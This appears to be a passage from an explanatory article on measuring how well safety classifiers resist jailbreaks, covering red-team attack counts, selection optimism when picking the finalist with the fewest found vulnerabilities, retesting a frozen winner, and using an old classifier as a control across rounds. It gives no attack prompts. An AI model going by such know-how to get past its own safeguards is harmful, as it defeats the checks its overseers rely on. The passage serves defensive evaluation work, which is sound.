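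Red-teamers succeed more often per hour when the goal is easier, so a developer could count attacks that get an answer to one question rather than six. This works only if both counts tend to rank classifiers the same way, which needs checking because a classifier may be good at stopping general strategies but poor at stopping attacks on a single topic.

Choosing the finalist with the fewest vulnerabilities brings back selection optimism. Suppose three finalists are equally good, and attackers would find an average of two vulnerabilities in each within the budget. There is a 35% chance that they will find none in at least one finalist, which would then win with a perfect record. The developer should therefore freeze the winner, including its threshold, have new attackers test it with a further budget, and report the result of that round. If the developer then repairs the weaknesses found,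 the repaired classifier is a new candidate, and the old result no longer describes it.

### Measuring after release

A final round of red-teaming measures the classifier as it stands on the day the round ends. Attackers will have more time afterwards, and they share what they learn. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve, as his team has seen over two years. OpenAI continued its automated and external testing after releasing GPT-5.6.

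Repeated rounds show a trend only if the developer can separate changes in the classifier from changes in the attackers. One way is to have the attackers in each round also attack an old classifier, as a control. Suppose attackers need 20 hours to break the January classifier in January, and the July attackers need 10 hours to break that same classifier and 20 hours to break its replacement. The replacement is twice as hard to break, and the attackers have become twice as fast. Without the control, the developer would see only 20 hours in both rounds and miss both changes.
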